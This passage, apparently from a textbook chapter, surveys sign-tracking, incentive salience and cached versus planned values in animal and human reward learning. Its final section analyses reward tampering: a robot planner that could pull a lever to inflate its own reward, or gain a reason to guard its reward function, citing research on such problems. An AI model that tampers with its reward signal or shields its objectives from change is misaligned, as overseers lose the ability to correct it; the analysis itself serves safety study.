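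Both models fit the dopamine and drug results reasonably well, but Kaveri and Nakahara assume that the sign component leads a rat to the lever and the goal component leads it to the tray. In Lesaint's model, the preference for the tray follows from planning the shortest route to food. Lesaint's model also makes a clearer prediction about devaluation. Approach to the lever depends on a cached value and should persist when the food loses its value, while approach to the tray depends on planning and should decline.

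### When the food goes bad

Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, tested this with 48 rats that had learned that the lever came before a drop of sugar water. They then devalued the sugar water for half the rats by pairing it with illness in the home cage. In a test without sugar water, these rats went to the tray less than before but pressed the lever slightly more. Nearly all of the change came from the goal-trackers.

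Lesaint's model predicts this, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The drop in tray entries was not quite statistically significant by itself, though the shift from tray to lever was. The experiment also had few clear sign-trackers. Morrison and colleagues divided their rats at the median score of −0.466, so some of their "sign-trackers" went to the tray more than to the lever.

Those rats also kept going to the tray after the sugar was spoiled. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the tray itself may have become an attractive cue for them. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (Nasser, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result with a light that came before food pellets. After the pellets were paired with illness, the rats that later proved to be sign-trackers kept going to the tray when the light came on, while others went less often.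 So going to the tray doesn't prove that a rat is planning.

Nasser and colleagues also taught rats that a sound came before a light that already predicted food. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers learned to respond to the sound equally. A TD theorist might have expected goal-trackers to learn less about the sound if they had no cached value for the light, though they could have inferred that the sound led to food.

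Other experiments found that sign-tracking does depend on the value of the food. Cleland and Davey trained rats with two levers and two rewards, repeatedly switching which lever was paired with which reward, and found that devaluation then reduced lever pressing. Derman and colleagues (2018) also found that sign-tracking fell after devaluation. These results show that sign-tracking can be flexible, but researchers need to test sign-trackers and goal-trackers in the same experiment to find out whether sign-tracking is less flexible than goal-tracking.

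In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020), Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues let rats fill up on either the training pellets or ordinary chow before a test, so that only the type of food differed. After five training sessions, goal-trackers responded less when full of pellets than when full of chow, but sign-trackers did not. After 17 sessions, both groups responded less when full of pellets. Longer training had made the sign-trackers more sensitive to the food's value, whereas rats that press a lever to earn food usually become less sensitive with longer training. In a separate group trained for 17 sessions, the researchers devalued the pellets with illness instead, and the sign-trackers did not respond less.

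Duffer and colleagues devalued the pellets in the test chamber itself. Some of their 11 rats ate pellets there on alternate days and then received an injection that made them ill.

| Experiment | How the food lost its appeal | Training sessions | Sign-tracking | Goal-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Illness, in the home cage | 7 or 15 | Did not fall | Fell |
| Keefer and colleagues | Eating to fullness | 5 | Did not fall | Fell |
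| Keefer and colleagues | Eating to fullness | 17 | Fell | Fell |
| Keefer and colleagues | Illness, in the home cage | 17 | Did not fall | Fell (with intermediate rats included) |
| Duffer and colleagues | Illness, in the test chamber | 7 | Fell almost to zero | Fell almost to zero |

Keefer and colleagues suggest that sign-trackers can adjust their behavior when they are full during the test, but not when they must infer the food's value from an illness they had elsewhere. This fits the results after long training but doesn't explain why fullness had no effect after five sessions.

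Duffer's result may have a simpler explanation: the rats had repeatedly eaten from that tray and become ill, so they may have come to dislike the tray or the chamber, which would reduce all their activity there. The days they spent in the chamber without food or illness should have limited this dislike but might not have prevented it. A home-cage aversion might also fail to carry over to the chamber, but this can't fully explain Morrison's result, because the goal-trackers' aversion did carry over.

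Sign-tracking often continues after the food loses value, even when goal-tracking declines, as we would expect if the rat relied on a cached value for the lever. But the rat may also be using some memory of the food, especially after long training, and researchers can't tell from its approach alone whether it is.

### Sign-tracking in people

Human studies usually measure where people look. A picture appears on one part of a screen, and then a coin or other reward appears on another. Experimenters count looking at the picture as sign-tracking and looking at the place where the reward will appear as goal-tracking. According to Keefer and colleagues, De Tommaso and colleagues found that eating until full reduced people's goal-tracking but not their sign-tracking, as in some of the rat experiments.

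In visual search studies, people take longer to find a target when the display includes something that signals a high reward. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme report that cues with uncertain rewards attract attention even when this makes people perform worse. This finding is the nearest human parallel to the pigeons. But visual search has no equivalent of the food tray, so it can't distinguish goal-trackers from people who are less distractible.

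Much of the interest in human sign-tracking comes from addiction research, because sign-tracking rats are more prone to relapse when they encounter drug cues. Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues (2026), in *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol*, tested 159 healthy volunteers, mostly in their early twenties. A patterned rectangle appeared for three seconds, and on 80% of trials a coin worth points then appeared at the other end of the screen. The researchers used participants' gaze to class 14% as sign-trackers, 57% as goal-trackers and 29% as intermediate.

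An earlier study by the same laboratory had found that sign-trackers drank more alcohol, but this one found no reliable difference. When the volunteers saw pairs of pictures, sign-trackers looked first at the alcohol picture slightly more often than the intermediate group did, but not reliably more often than goal-trackers did. With only about 22 sign-trackers, the study could easily have missed a small effect. A second experiment with 138 people used a picture of a lever that moved when they looked at it. Its results were inconclusive.

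So far, the distinction applies only loosely to people. A rat that goes to the lever has to leave the tray, while a person can glance at both ends of a screen in under a second. The volunteers' points earned them only on-screen badges, which Heck and colleagues think may have weakened the effects. People may also look at a picture because it predicts a coin, without valuing the picture itself. The pigeon experiment ruled out that explanation because the bird lost its grain whenever it pecked, but in this task the coin came just as often wherever people looked.

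## Incentive salience: wanting a cue and liking a reward

When Saunders and Robinson blocked dopamine in trained rats, sign-tracking fell before the rats could have learned anything new about the lever. A cue's attraction can apparently change without new learning. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have built a theory around this possibility. They call the attraction *incentive salience*, the power of a reward or its cue to draw attention and approach.

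### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge calls incentive salience "wanting" and the pleasure of a reward "liking". In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he uses the quotation marks for processes that researchers can detect in behaviour or in the brain, whether or not the person or animal feels anything. Ordinary wanting, without the marks, is a conscious desire for something a person expects to be good. The two kinds of wanting usually go together, but a drug can still attract someone who expects little pleasure from it and wishes to stop.

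"Wanting" also differs from learned value. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, define learned value by how good the reward has been and "wanting" by how strongly the cue motivates the animal when it meets it. The two are equal only if the animal's bodily state is the same as it was during learning.

Berridge describes an experiment in which faces shown too briefly to notice changed thirsty volunteers' motivation to drink, but not their ratings of their own mood. Those who saw happy faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who saw neutral ones, and would pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Such ratings might miss a small shift in mood, however.

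Rats can't report pleasure, so researchers measure "liking" from their reactions to tastes. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes sugar, but gapes and shakes its head when it tastes something unpleasant. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier work and tested rats after depleting their dopamine, and found that the rats still showed these reactions. They concluded that neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it depends on dopamine. The conclusion about learning contradicts the prediction-error hypothesis.

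Raising dopamine increases pursuit but, like lowering it, does not affect pleasure. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar and, separately, that a cue came before sugar. After an injection of amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which raises dopamine there, the rats pressed more than usual while the cue was on. They pressed no more than usual between cues or during an unrelated cue, so the drug had not simply made them more active. The extra dopamine also did not make their reactions to the taste of sugar more positive.

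In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute "wanting" to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and "liking" to smaller, more fragile ones that do not depend on dopamine. The evidence for the split is strong for sweet and salty tastes. Taste reactions can't measure the pleasure of company or of winning money, so it is harder to know whether the same split holds for those rewards.

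### A cue for disgusting salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) reported a clear case of "wanting" departing from learned value. They fitted each of 12 rats with a tube that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. One lever slid into the chamber, with its own sound, just before a squirt of water containing 9% salt, about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing.

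The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed, and none of the rats had tasted salt since the injections. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues at it, as they would for a pleasant taste.

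The sugar lever was as attractive as before, and the rats still ignored the third lever, so they had not become more interested in levers generally. Rats that had been goal-trackers in an earlier test changed as much as sign-trackers did.

The experimenters delivered salt again only after this. The rats now showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure at the taste as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many signs of disgust. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, with their sodium restored, the rats lost much of their interest in the lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

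A TD learner with one cached value for the lever would still have retreated when the lever first reappeared. As with devalued food, the lever's value would have stayed where training left it, say at −1, until the learner encountered the lever again and tasted what followed.

Storing a separate value for each bodily state could explain the choices of Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees, but it could not explain these rats' behavior, because they had never lacked sodium and so had no value stored for that state. Also, if one lever had come before salt and another before an electric shock, both might have a value of −1, and the values alone would not determine which lever should become attractive.

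### Adjusting reward for bodily state

Zhang and colleagues add the animal's present state to the TD formula:

"wanting" for a cue = r̃ + γV(s′)

Here r̃ (r tilde) is the reward that the cue directly predicts, adjusted for what the body needs now, and V(s′) is the learned value of whatever comes after that. The adjustment depends on a factor κ (kappa), which is 1 if the animal's state is the same as in training, above 1 if its need has grown, and below 1 if it has shrunk. Each need has its own κ. The formula has two versions.

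- If a reward becomes more or less attractive, as food does with hunger, r̃ = κr.
- If a reward turns from bad to good or from good to bad, r̃ = r + log κ.

In one simulation, training leaves a salt cue with a value of −1.3. Nothing of value follows the salt, so V(s′) is 0. With κ at 1, log κ is 0 and the cue's value stays at −1.3. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 5, log κ is about 1.61 and "wanting" becomes −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, so the rat approaches. Multiplying the value by κ would instead have given −6.5, and the rat would have retreated faster. The κ for sugar is still 1, so "wanting" for the sugar lever does not change.

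Adding log κ also preserves the order of the rewards. If three strengths of salt water are worth −1, −2 and −3, and log κ is 4, their values become 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest is still the best. Reversing the signs instead would make the most disgusting solution the most attractive.

In the multiplying version, a sudden increase in need should boost the value of the cue nearest the reward. In the light-tone-food chain, the tone directly predicts food worth 1, while the light directly predicts nothing and gets its value from the tone. With κ at 2, the tone's value rises to 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, but the light's value stays at 2 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

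Zhang and colleagues report recordings that fit this. They gave rats two cues in a row before sugar and recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Its neurons normally responded most to the first cue, as expected if they signal a TD error. Amphetamine increased their response to the second cue, starting with the cue's first presentation, without changing their response to sugar. Earlier binge-like doses, given weeks before the test, had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation assumes "wanting" peaks at the second cue, though the rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish more during that cue.

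*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* uses data from Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) to show a weakness in the adding version. In rats that had learned about a salt cue while their sodium was normal, the cue produced almost no dopamine response, whether or not they lacked sodium at the test. The formula adds log κ in only one of these tests, so it predicts a difference between them even if the rats had learned nothing about the cue.

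Cone's result also raises doubts about whether dopamine produces the sudden attraction to the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge found that activity in the midbrain area containing dopamine neurons rose only when the lever was present and the rats lacked sodium, but they measured a protein that active neurons make, not dopamine itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. The attraction of a salt cue might still depend on dopamine even if the appetite for salt does not, but the evidence that this attraction can change at once is much stronger than the evidence that dopamine causes the change.

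### Planning or several cached values

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that the κ formula needs information that a TD learner doesn't store. To apply the κ for sodium to the right lever, the rat has to know that this lever leads to salt, and it has to separate the reward that comes directly after the cue from everything later. A planner has this knowledge of what leads to what. Berridge co-wrote both papers, so he is partly criticizing his own model.

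Dayan and Berridge suggest that Pavlovian responses can involve a simple kind of planning, in which the lever brings the salty taste to mind and the brain evaluates that taste according to the body's present needs. Every memory the rat had of strong salt was bad, so the favourable evaluation is presumably inborn. Rats that lack sodium still respond to cues for salt after surgical removal of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain most associated with reasoning, so the calculation can't be very elaborate. Dayan and Berridge say nobody has yet worked out a full algorithm for it.

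This would differ from the planning that guides lever pressing for food. Balleine's full rats kept pressing until they had tasted the food while full, and some experimenters have similarly found that rats newly in need of salt don't work for it until they have tasted it. Zhang and colleagues add that cue-triggered pressing fades as soon as the cue ends. If a rat were pressing because it had worked out that sugar was now worth more, it is hard to see why it would stop a moment later.

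Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, avoid planning altogether. Their learner keeps a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food, water and salt, and learns each one by the ordinary TD rule. When it has to act, it adds them up, weighted by its current needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

V₁ is the cue's value for the first kind of reward, and m₁ is how much the animal needs that reward now. Suppose the salt lever has a value of 1 for salt and 0 for sugar. *Neural Networks With Motivation*, which describes a related model, sets the weight for salt at −1 normally and +1 when sodium is short. The salt lever's total value goes from −1 to +1 as soon as the need arises. The sugar lever has no salt value, so its total value stays the same.

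This model caches all its values, so the salt experiment rules out a single cached number but not caching itself. However, the learner must track each kind of reward before it needs to, and the model can't separate rewards of the same kind. Two flavours of pellet would both count as food, yet Burke's rats learned which cue went with which flavour.

The κ formula and Reward Bases also make different predictions for chains of cues. If hunger doubles the weight on food, Reward Bases doubles the value of the light as well as the tone, from 0.9 to 1.8. The amphetamine recordings fit the κ formula better on this point, but a test with hunger would be more convincing because a drug is not a bodily need.

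If the brain works like Reward Bases, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues found signs of this in recordings from one monkey, in which some neurons responded more to pictures that predicted juice and others to pictures that predicted banana. They had data from only 19 neurons and call the test preliminary. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports better evidence that needs affect the responses to different cues separately. In hungry mice, dopamine neurons responded about 1.6 times as strongly to a food cue as to a water cue, and in thirsty mice they responded nearly twice as strongly to the water cue as to the food cue. The neurons still responded clearly to the cue for the reward the mice didn't need, so need changed the strength of the response but didn't determine whether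 it occurred.

Neither model explains why salt is good for an animal that lacks it. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, define reward as movement towards the body's ideal state. In the simplest case, if the ideal sodium level is 10 and a drink adds 2, a rat at 6 gets a reward of +2 because its shortfall drops from 4 to 2. A rat already at 10 gets a reward of −2 because it ends up 2 too high. Dopamine responses in living rats roughly follow this pattern. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, delivered salt water to sodium-depleted rats until some were sated. In those rats, the dopamine response to salt dropped sharply just before they stopped reacting to it with appetite.

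The rat can't observe its sodium level rising as it drinks, so Duriez and colleagues assume that it uses taste to predict the rise. This explains why sodium-depleted rats drink lithium chloride as readily as ordinary salt if they have no experience of either. Lithium chloride tastes much the same, but it makes rats ill and doesn't relieve the sodium shortage. An inborn need can make a taste attractive even when the substance doesn't meet that need.

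### What the cue keeps from the past

Bodily need doesn't always change a cue's value so neatly. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes an experiment by Aw and colleagues in which 11 animals found food in one arm of a maze when they were hungry and in the other when they were nearly full. When given a choice, they preferred the arm they had learned about while hungry, even if they were now full. If they had valued the food according to their present need, they should have valued both arms equally. Their preference seems to reflect a stored value of how rewarding the food had been during learning.

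*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* provides evidence of both processes in the same rats, whose dopamine response to a tone that predicted food pellets fell at once after a meal. The response fell whether the rats had filled up on pellets or ordinary chow. If they were planning from the knowledge that the tone meant pellets, a meal of pellets should have reduced the response more than a meal of chow. A general adjustment for hunger fits this result better.

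But when the experimenters started pairing the tone with pellets again, the response to the tone quickly returned to its earlier level, although the rats had just eaten. If hunger simply multiplied the response, the response should have stayed low. The pellet still triggered as much dopamine release as it had before the meal, so each new pairing may have rebuilt the tone's value as if the rats were still hungry.

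The experiments in which rats kept working for the cue to a spoiled food are harder to reconcile with the salt experiment. In both, the reward's value changed while the cue was absent, but only the salt cue's value changed with it. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a lack of sodium acts directly on the brain systems that evaluate salt, whereas illness adds a new memory that competes with older, pleasant ones. They also suggest that after long training an animal may remember only that "something tasty" is coming. Spoiling one particular food would not change that memory, so the animal would appear to be using a cached value when it was actually planning with a vague idea of the outcome.

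*Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* also found that some responses to a cue changed when the outcome lost its value and others did not. The responses that persisted may have relied on a memory of what the outcome looked like or where it appeared. Persistence after devaluation is therefore weaker evidence for cached value than the lever experiments suggest.

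So an animal can learn what a cue predicts and, each time it meets the cue, recalculate the cue's attraction from that prediction and its current need, rather than only copying value from the reward. In the salt experiment, the result was the opposite of anything the rats had experienced, while in Aw's maze, past reward determined the result. TD learning describes results like the maze's well, but with a single value for each cue it cannot produce results like the salt experiment's.

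### How uniform the effect is in addiction

Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction applies the same idea to drugs. Repeated use makes the brain's dopamine systems lastingly more reactive, so cues for the drug trigger more and more "wanting" even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. In the formula, κ for the drug rises and stays high. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* reports that cues for sweets, and pictures of cigarettes shown to smokers, led people to consume more even after they had had their fill.

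Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues (2026), in *When cues take the wheel*, reviewed experiments on alcohol use disorder, binge eating, gambling and internet gaming. They did not find the uniform effect of cues that would be expected if one process were behind all such behaviour. Cues can capture attention, make people work harder at what they are already doing, or sway a choice between options, and these effects vary with the reward, the task and the person. For example, alcohol cues may give one person with alcohol use disorder an urge to drink and another person none. However, brain imaging shows that cues for alcohol, food and gambling engage many of the same circuits.

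Part of the difficulty is that most studies measure craving or bodily arousal. Bode and colleagues point out that craving often doesn't lead to use, and that people sometimes act on a cue without any strong desire. We would expect this if "wanting" and conscious desire are separate, but it also makes craving questionnaires a poor measure of "wanting". Bode and colleagues favour tests of whether a cue changes what people do, like the tests in which a sound made rats press harder for sugar.

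*Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, another 2026 review, accepts that drug cues can trigger craving when people expect less pleasure than before. It adds that repeated use brings habits, tolerance, withdrawal and stress. Someone who keeps taking a drug that no longer gives pleasure may be responding to its cues, repeating a habit or trying to stop feeling ill. The drug-taking alone doesn't show which.

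## Cached values and planning as two ways of pursuing reward

Psychologists call a rat's lever pressing *goal-directed* if the rat presses because of an outcome it expects and wants, and a *habit* if the lever triggers pressing regardless of the outcome's current value. Similarly, someone who keeps taking a drug out of habit may not be acting on any expectation of what the drug will do. Computer scientists distinguish *model-based* control, which is planning, from *model-free* control, which relies on cached values or a stored policy. Many researchers treat the two distinctions as the same, equating goal-directed action with planning and habit with caching.

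### One small task solved both ways

Daw and colleagues compare the two kinds of control in a task where a rat can either press a lever or go to the food tray. Pressing the lever drops a pellet into the tray, and the rat then gets the pellet, a reward of 1, by going to the tray. If the rat goes to the tray before pressing the lever, or presses again when the pellet is already there, the trial ends without food.

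| Situation | Action | What a planner remembers | What a caching learner stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Press the lever | A pellet drops into the tray | 1 |
| Start | Go to the tray | No food | 0 |
| Pellet in tray | Go to the tray | The rat eats the pellet | 1 |
| Pellet in tray | Press the lever | No food | 0 |

At the start, the planner follows each branch to its end. Going straight to the tray leads to nothing, while pressing and then going to the tray leads to a pellet worth 1, so it presses. The caching learner compares its stored values, 1 for pressing and 0 for going straight to the tray, and also presses. If the pellet becomes worthless, the planner only has to change the value of eating a pellet to 0 for every branch to end in 0, while the caching learner still has a stored value of 1 for pressing.

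The planner also learns faster. After one pellet it knows the whole route, while a caching learner has passed value back only as far as going to the tray. But planning takes more computation at the moment of choice. With two actions at each of ten steps, a planner has 1,024 sequences to compare, while a caching learner compares only two values at each step.

A learner can also plan a few steps ahead and then use a cached value for the situation it has reached. Daw and colleagues suggest that rats may do this when they work for a light. The rat would work out that the lever produces the light, then use the light's cached value without considering what the light leads to. This would explain how rats can learn a new action to produce the cue for a food that now disgusts them.

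### Habits in rats

Adams and Dickinson developed the outcome-devaluation test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) credits Dickinson and colleagues with first showing that long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation. The usual interpretation is that repetition had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

Long training doesn't always have this effect. Daw and colleagues report that rats that can earn two different foods through two different actions stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Going to the tray, the last step before the food, also seems to stay sensitive when lever pressing does not, though Daw and colleagues consider this evidence less persuasive.

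Brain damage can shift control of an action toward either planning or cached values. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, or loss of its dopamine supply, rats press less for devalued food even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained rats keep pressing for devalued food. This is good evidence for two systems, because each can control the same action when the other is disabled.

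Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found a more complicated sequence when they tested rats after 2, 8, 16 or 31 daily sessions. They devalued the food by letting the rats fill up on it, and the rats pressed less for it only after 16 sessions. After 2 sessions the rats also pressed an unfamiliar lever about as readily as the trained one, so they had probably not yet learned which action produced the food. Iguchi and colleagues note that other laboratories have found sensitivity to devaluation after very little training, and suggest that their albino rats may learn slowly. Still, a rat that ignores devaluation early in training need not be acting out of habit.

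### Which system is more certain

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain acts on whichever value estimate is less uncertain, the planner's or the caching learner's. A planner makes good use of limited experience, so it has the advantage early on. But each step of looking ahead adds some error that practice doesn't remove. A caching learner starts out less certain because it learns more slowly, but it retrieves a stored estimate instead of calculating one by looking ahead.

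In the simulations, planning controlled the lever press at first, and caching took over with practice. Planning kept control of going to the tray, which required looking ahead one less step. It also kept control when there were two actions and two foods, because the learner had to spread its experience over more situations, so its cached values stayed uncertain.

This explains the general pattern in rats and why having both systems would be useful. It is weaker evidence for how the brain chooses between them, because the modellers decide how much error each step adds. A more demanding test is possible because rats often have to taste a food while full before they stop working for it. Daw and colleagues think tasting the food while full makes the planner's estimates more certain, which lets the planner take control from the cache. If so, rats whose caching system is disabled should stop working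 for the food without having to taste it first.

### The search for habits in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people form habits with practice too. Participants spent one or three days pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did. But the study had only 31 participants, and de Wit and colleagues found no such effect of training in five experiments.

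In one of these experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and counted how often the students still pressed the pedal for it. Others used loud noise or a game with points, and two closely copied Tricomi's procedure. In one of these copies, the three-day group pressed about 11,400 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100 times, yet both groups cut back similarly on pressing for the snack they had just filled up on.

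De Wit and colleagues think that people may form habits but easily override them in a quiet laboratory with a simple task. Some researchers who repeated Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of training, but they concluded that one day of training may have been enough to form a habit, because most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only that long.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of those participants still wanted the snack, if only to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing. The students who adjusted less tended to rate the losing outcome as less unpleasant, and some had apparently misunderstood the instructions. Longer training again did not produce habits.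 Of the 52 students trained for three days, 40 clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 trained for one day.

Time pressure gives better evidence of human habits. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained people for six days to give one of two responses to each of four coloured buildings, then reversed the correct response for two of the buildings. With less than half a second to prepare, people were right on 64% of trials with the reversed buildings and 89% with the others. With more time, they made far fewer of the old responses. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* also found that extra practice biased people's quick responses but had little effect on slower ones.

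In a second experiment with the same training, Rafei and colleagues devalued an outcome instead, and people had to stop responding to the buildings that led to it. The number of unwanted responses did not fall with more preparation time, partly because people with very little time often failed to respond at all. Once Rafei and colleagues corrected for this, the number fell slightly with more time.

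The old responses that people revert to under time pressure could come from a direct link between a building and a response, like the policy that the actor stores in an actor-critic learner. Such a link need not include any value. These experiments are therefore good evidence that practice has a lasting effect that people can override, but they don't show that the effect comes from a cached value.

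### The two-step task

In 2011 Daw and colleagues introduced a task for detecting cached values in people's choices from one trial to the next. In a typical version, a participant first chooses between two colours, such as blue and green. As *Active inference and the two-step task* describes, each first choice leads to one second stage with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. For example, blue might usually lead to a pair of shapes on the left, and green to a pair on the right. The participant then chooses one of the two shapes and may win a point. Each shape's chance of winning changes over time, so the participant has to keep learning.

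Trials with a rare transition distinguish the two strategies. Suppose the participant chooses blue, reaches the right-hand pair through a rare transition, and wins. A caching learner that credits the win to its first choice will tend to choose blue again. A planner will switch to green, because green is more likely to lead to the right-hand pair. If that pair is now worth 1 and the other pair 0, the planner values green at 0.7 and blue at 0.3.

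People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. They tend to repeat a choice that won, especially if the win followed a common transition. People may be using both systems, but this mixture doesn't prove that they plan. Simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that a learner without any planning can look as if it plans. For example, it could treat "I last won with the right-hand pair" as a separate situation and cache a high value for green in that situation. It would then switch to green after the rare win without planning.

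The task can also fail to detect planning in people who are capable of it. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning brings little extra reward in the original version, so participants have little reason to plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports no sign of planning in the task, either in patients with damage to the front of the brain or in the comparison groups. In a more complex game, where players try to get four pieces in a row, the patients looked less far ahead. The two-step task is therefore a poor measure of how much a particular person plans.

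### Planning can change cached values

The two systems may also work together. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, added irrelevant shapes to the first choice of the two-step task and told participants that only the colour affected what came next. At the end of each trial, participants rated how likely one of these shapes was to be rewarding.

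A shape's rating rose if the participant had won after choosing it, as it would in a caching learner that credits whatever was present. But in a group of 26 people, the ratings also depended on whether the transition was common or rare. A win raised the rating more if it followed a common transition, and after a loss the rating was higher if the transition had been rare. Participants seem to have worked backwards from the outcome to the colour that would normally have led there, and this affected how they valued the shape that came with that colour. In another group of 21 people, who did not know that colour determined the transitions, ratings depended only on whether they had won.

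Engineers have used this combination for decades in a design called DYNA. Between actions, the learner simulates sequences of events with its model, then updates its cached values as if the events had happened. Doody and colleagues' results suggest that people do something similar, but participants with the full instructions did not use the irrelevant shapes when choosing, and ratings measure cached value less directly than choices do.

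Imagined experience also complicates the devaluation test. Suppose a rat becomes ill after eating pellets in its home cage, then replays the sequence from pressing the lever to eating the pellet. The cached value of pressing could fall before the rat returned to the lever, and the rat would then press less, as a planner would, without planning at the lever.

### The successor representation

There is also an intermediate method, which Dayan introduced in 1993 and called the *successor representation*. The learner caches how often each state will follow from where it is now, with later arrivals counting for less, and stores the reward in each state separately. It then calculates

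V(s) = M(s, s₁)R(s₁) + M(s, s₂)R(s₂) + …

Here M(s, s₁) is the discounted number of times the learner expects to arrive in state s₁ after leaving s, and R(s₁) is the reward for arriving there. In the chain of light, tone and food, the food comes two steps after the light, so M(light, food) is 0.9. If the food is worth 1, the light is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the food becomes disgusting and R(food) drops to −1, the light's value becomes −0.9 at once, even if the animal has not seen the light since.

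The learner acquires the M values by the TD rule, with arrivals at a state in place of reward, so they are cached and can become outdated. Suppose that, on trials that start with the tone, the animal finds that the tone no longer leads to food. A planner would immediately value the light less. A learner with a successor representation would still have 0.9 stored for reaching food from the light, and would have to pass through the light again to correct it. This learner therefore responds differently from a planner when the route changes, but not when the food is devalued.

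Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* models an experiment in which hungry rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get a pellet. When full, they performed the second action less but the first as often as before. If they had already eaten some pellets while full, they performed the first action less too. In the model, part of the first action's value comes from a successor representation and falls as soon as the rat lowers its estimate of the pellet's worth. The rest of its value is an ordinary cached value.

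In Dayan's simulation, the part that responds to devaluation mattered mainly in the middle of training. Iguchi's rats were also sensitive to devaluation only in the middle of training. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it shows that when animals become sensitive to devaluation and later lose that sensitivity, they need not have started planning and then switched to cached values.

### What each learner pursues

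In the lever task, a caching learner stores only four numbers. It favours situations and actions with high values, but nothing in it stands for the pellet or for the reward signal that produced those values. It can still end up pursuing the signal, because if it happens to press a lever that triggers the signal directly, that lever gains value just as a food lever would. But it cannot work out that an untried lever would trigger the signal.

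A planner with a good enough model can work out what an untried lever does. It also needs a standard for scoring the outcomes it predicts, because knowing that pressing the lever leads to a pellet doesn't establish whether a pellet is better than nothing. That standard determines what the planner pursues.

Suppose a robot delivers one cup to a kitchen on each step and has ten steps left. Its reward function gives 1 for each cup. A lever beside the robot permanently resets the reward function to give 10 on every step, whatever the robot does. Pulling the lever takes one step and delivers no cup. The robot has all of this information.

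| How the planner scores imagined futures | Score for delivering cups | Score for pulling the lever first | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward signal it will receive | 10 | 90 | Pulls the lever |
| By its present reward function, allowing for how its later choices will change | 10 | 9 at most, and 0 if it then stops delivering | Leaves the lever and has a reason to guard it |
| By its present reward function, ignoring how its later choices will change | 10 | 9 | Leaves the lever but has no reason to guard it |
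| By values learned from earlier deliveries | 10 | 9 at most, if it has learned no value for the reset itself | Leaves the lever, unless its values change |

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference between the first standard and the next two as a difference in what the planner adds up. Let R₁ be the reward function at step 1, R₂ the one at step 2, and so on. A planner that maximizes its future signal scores a sequence of states by

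R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

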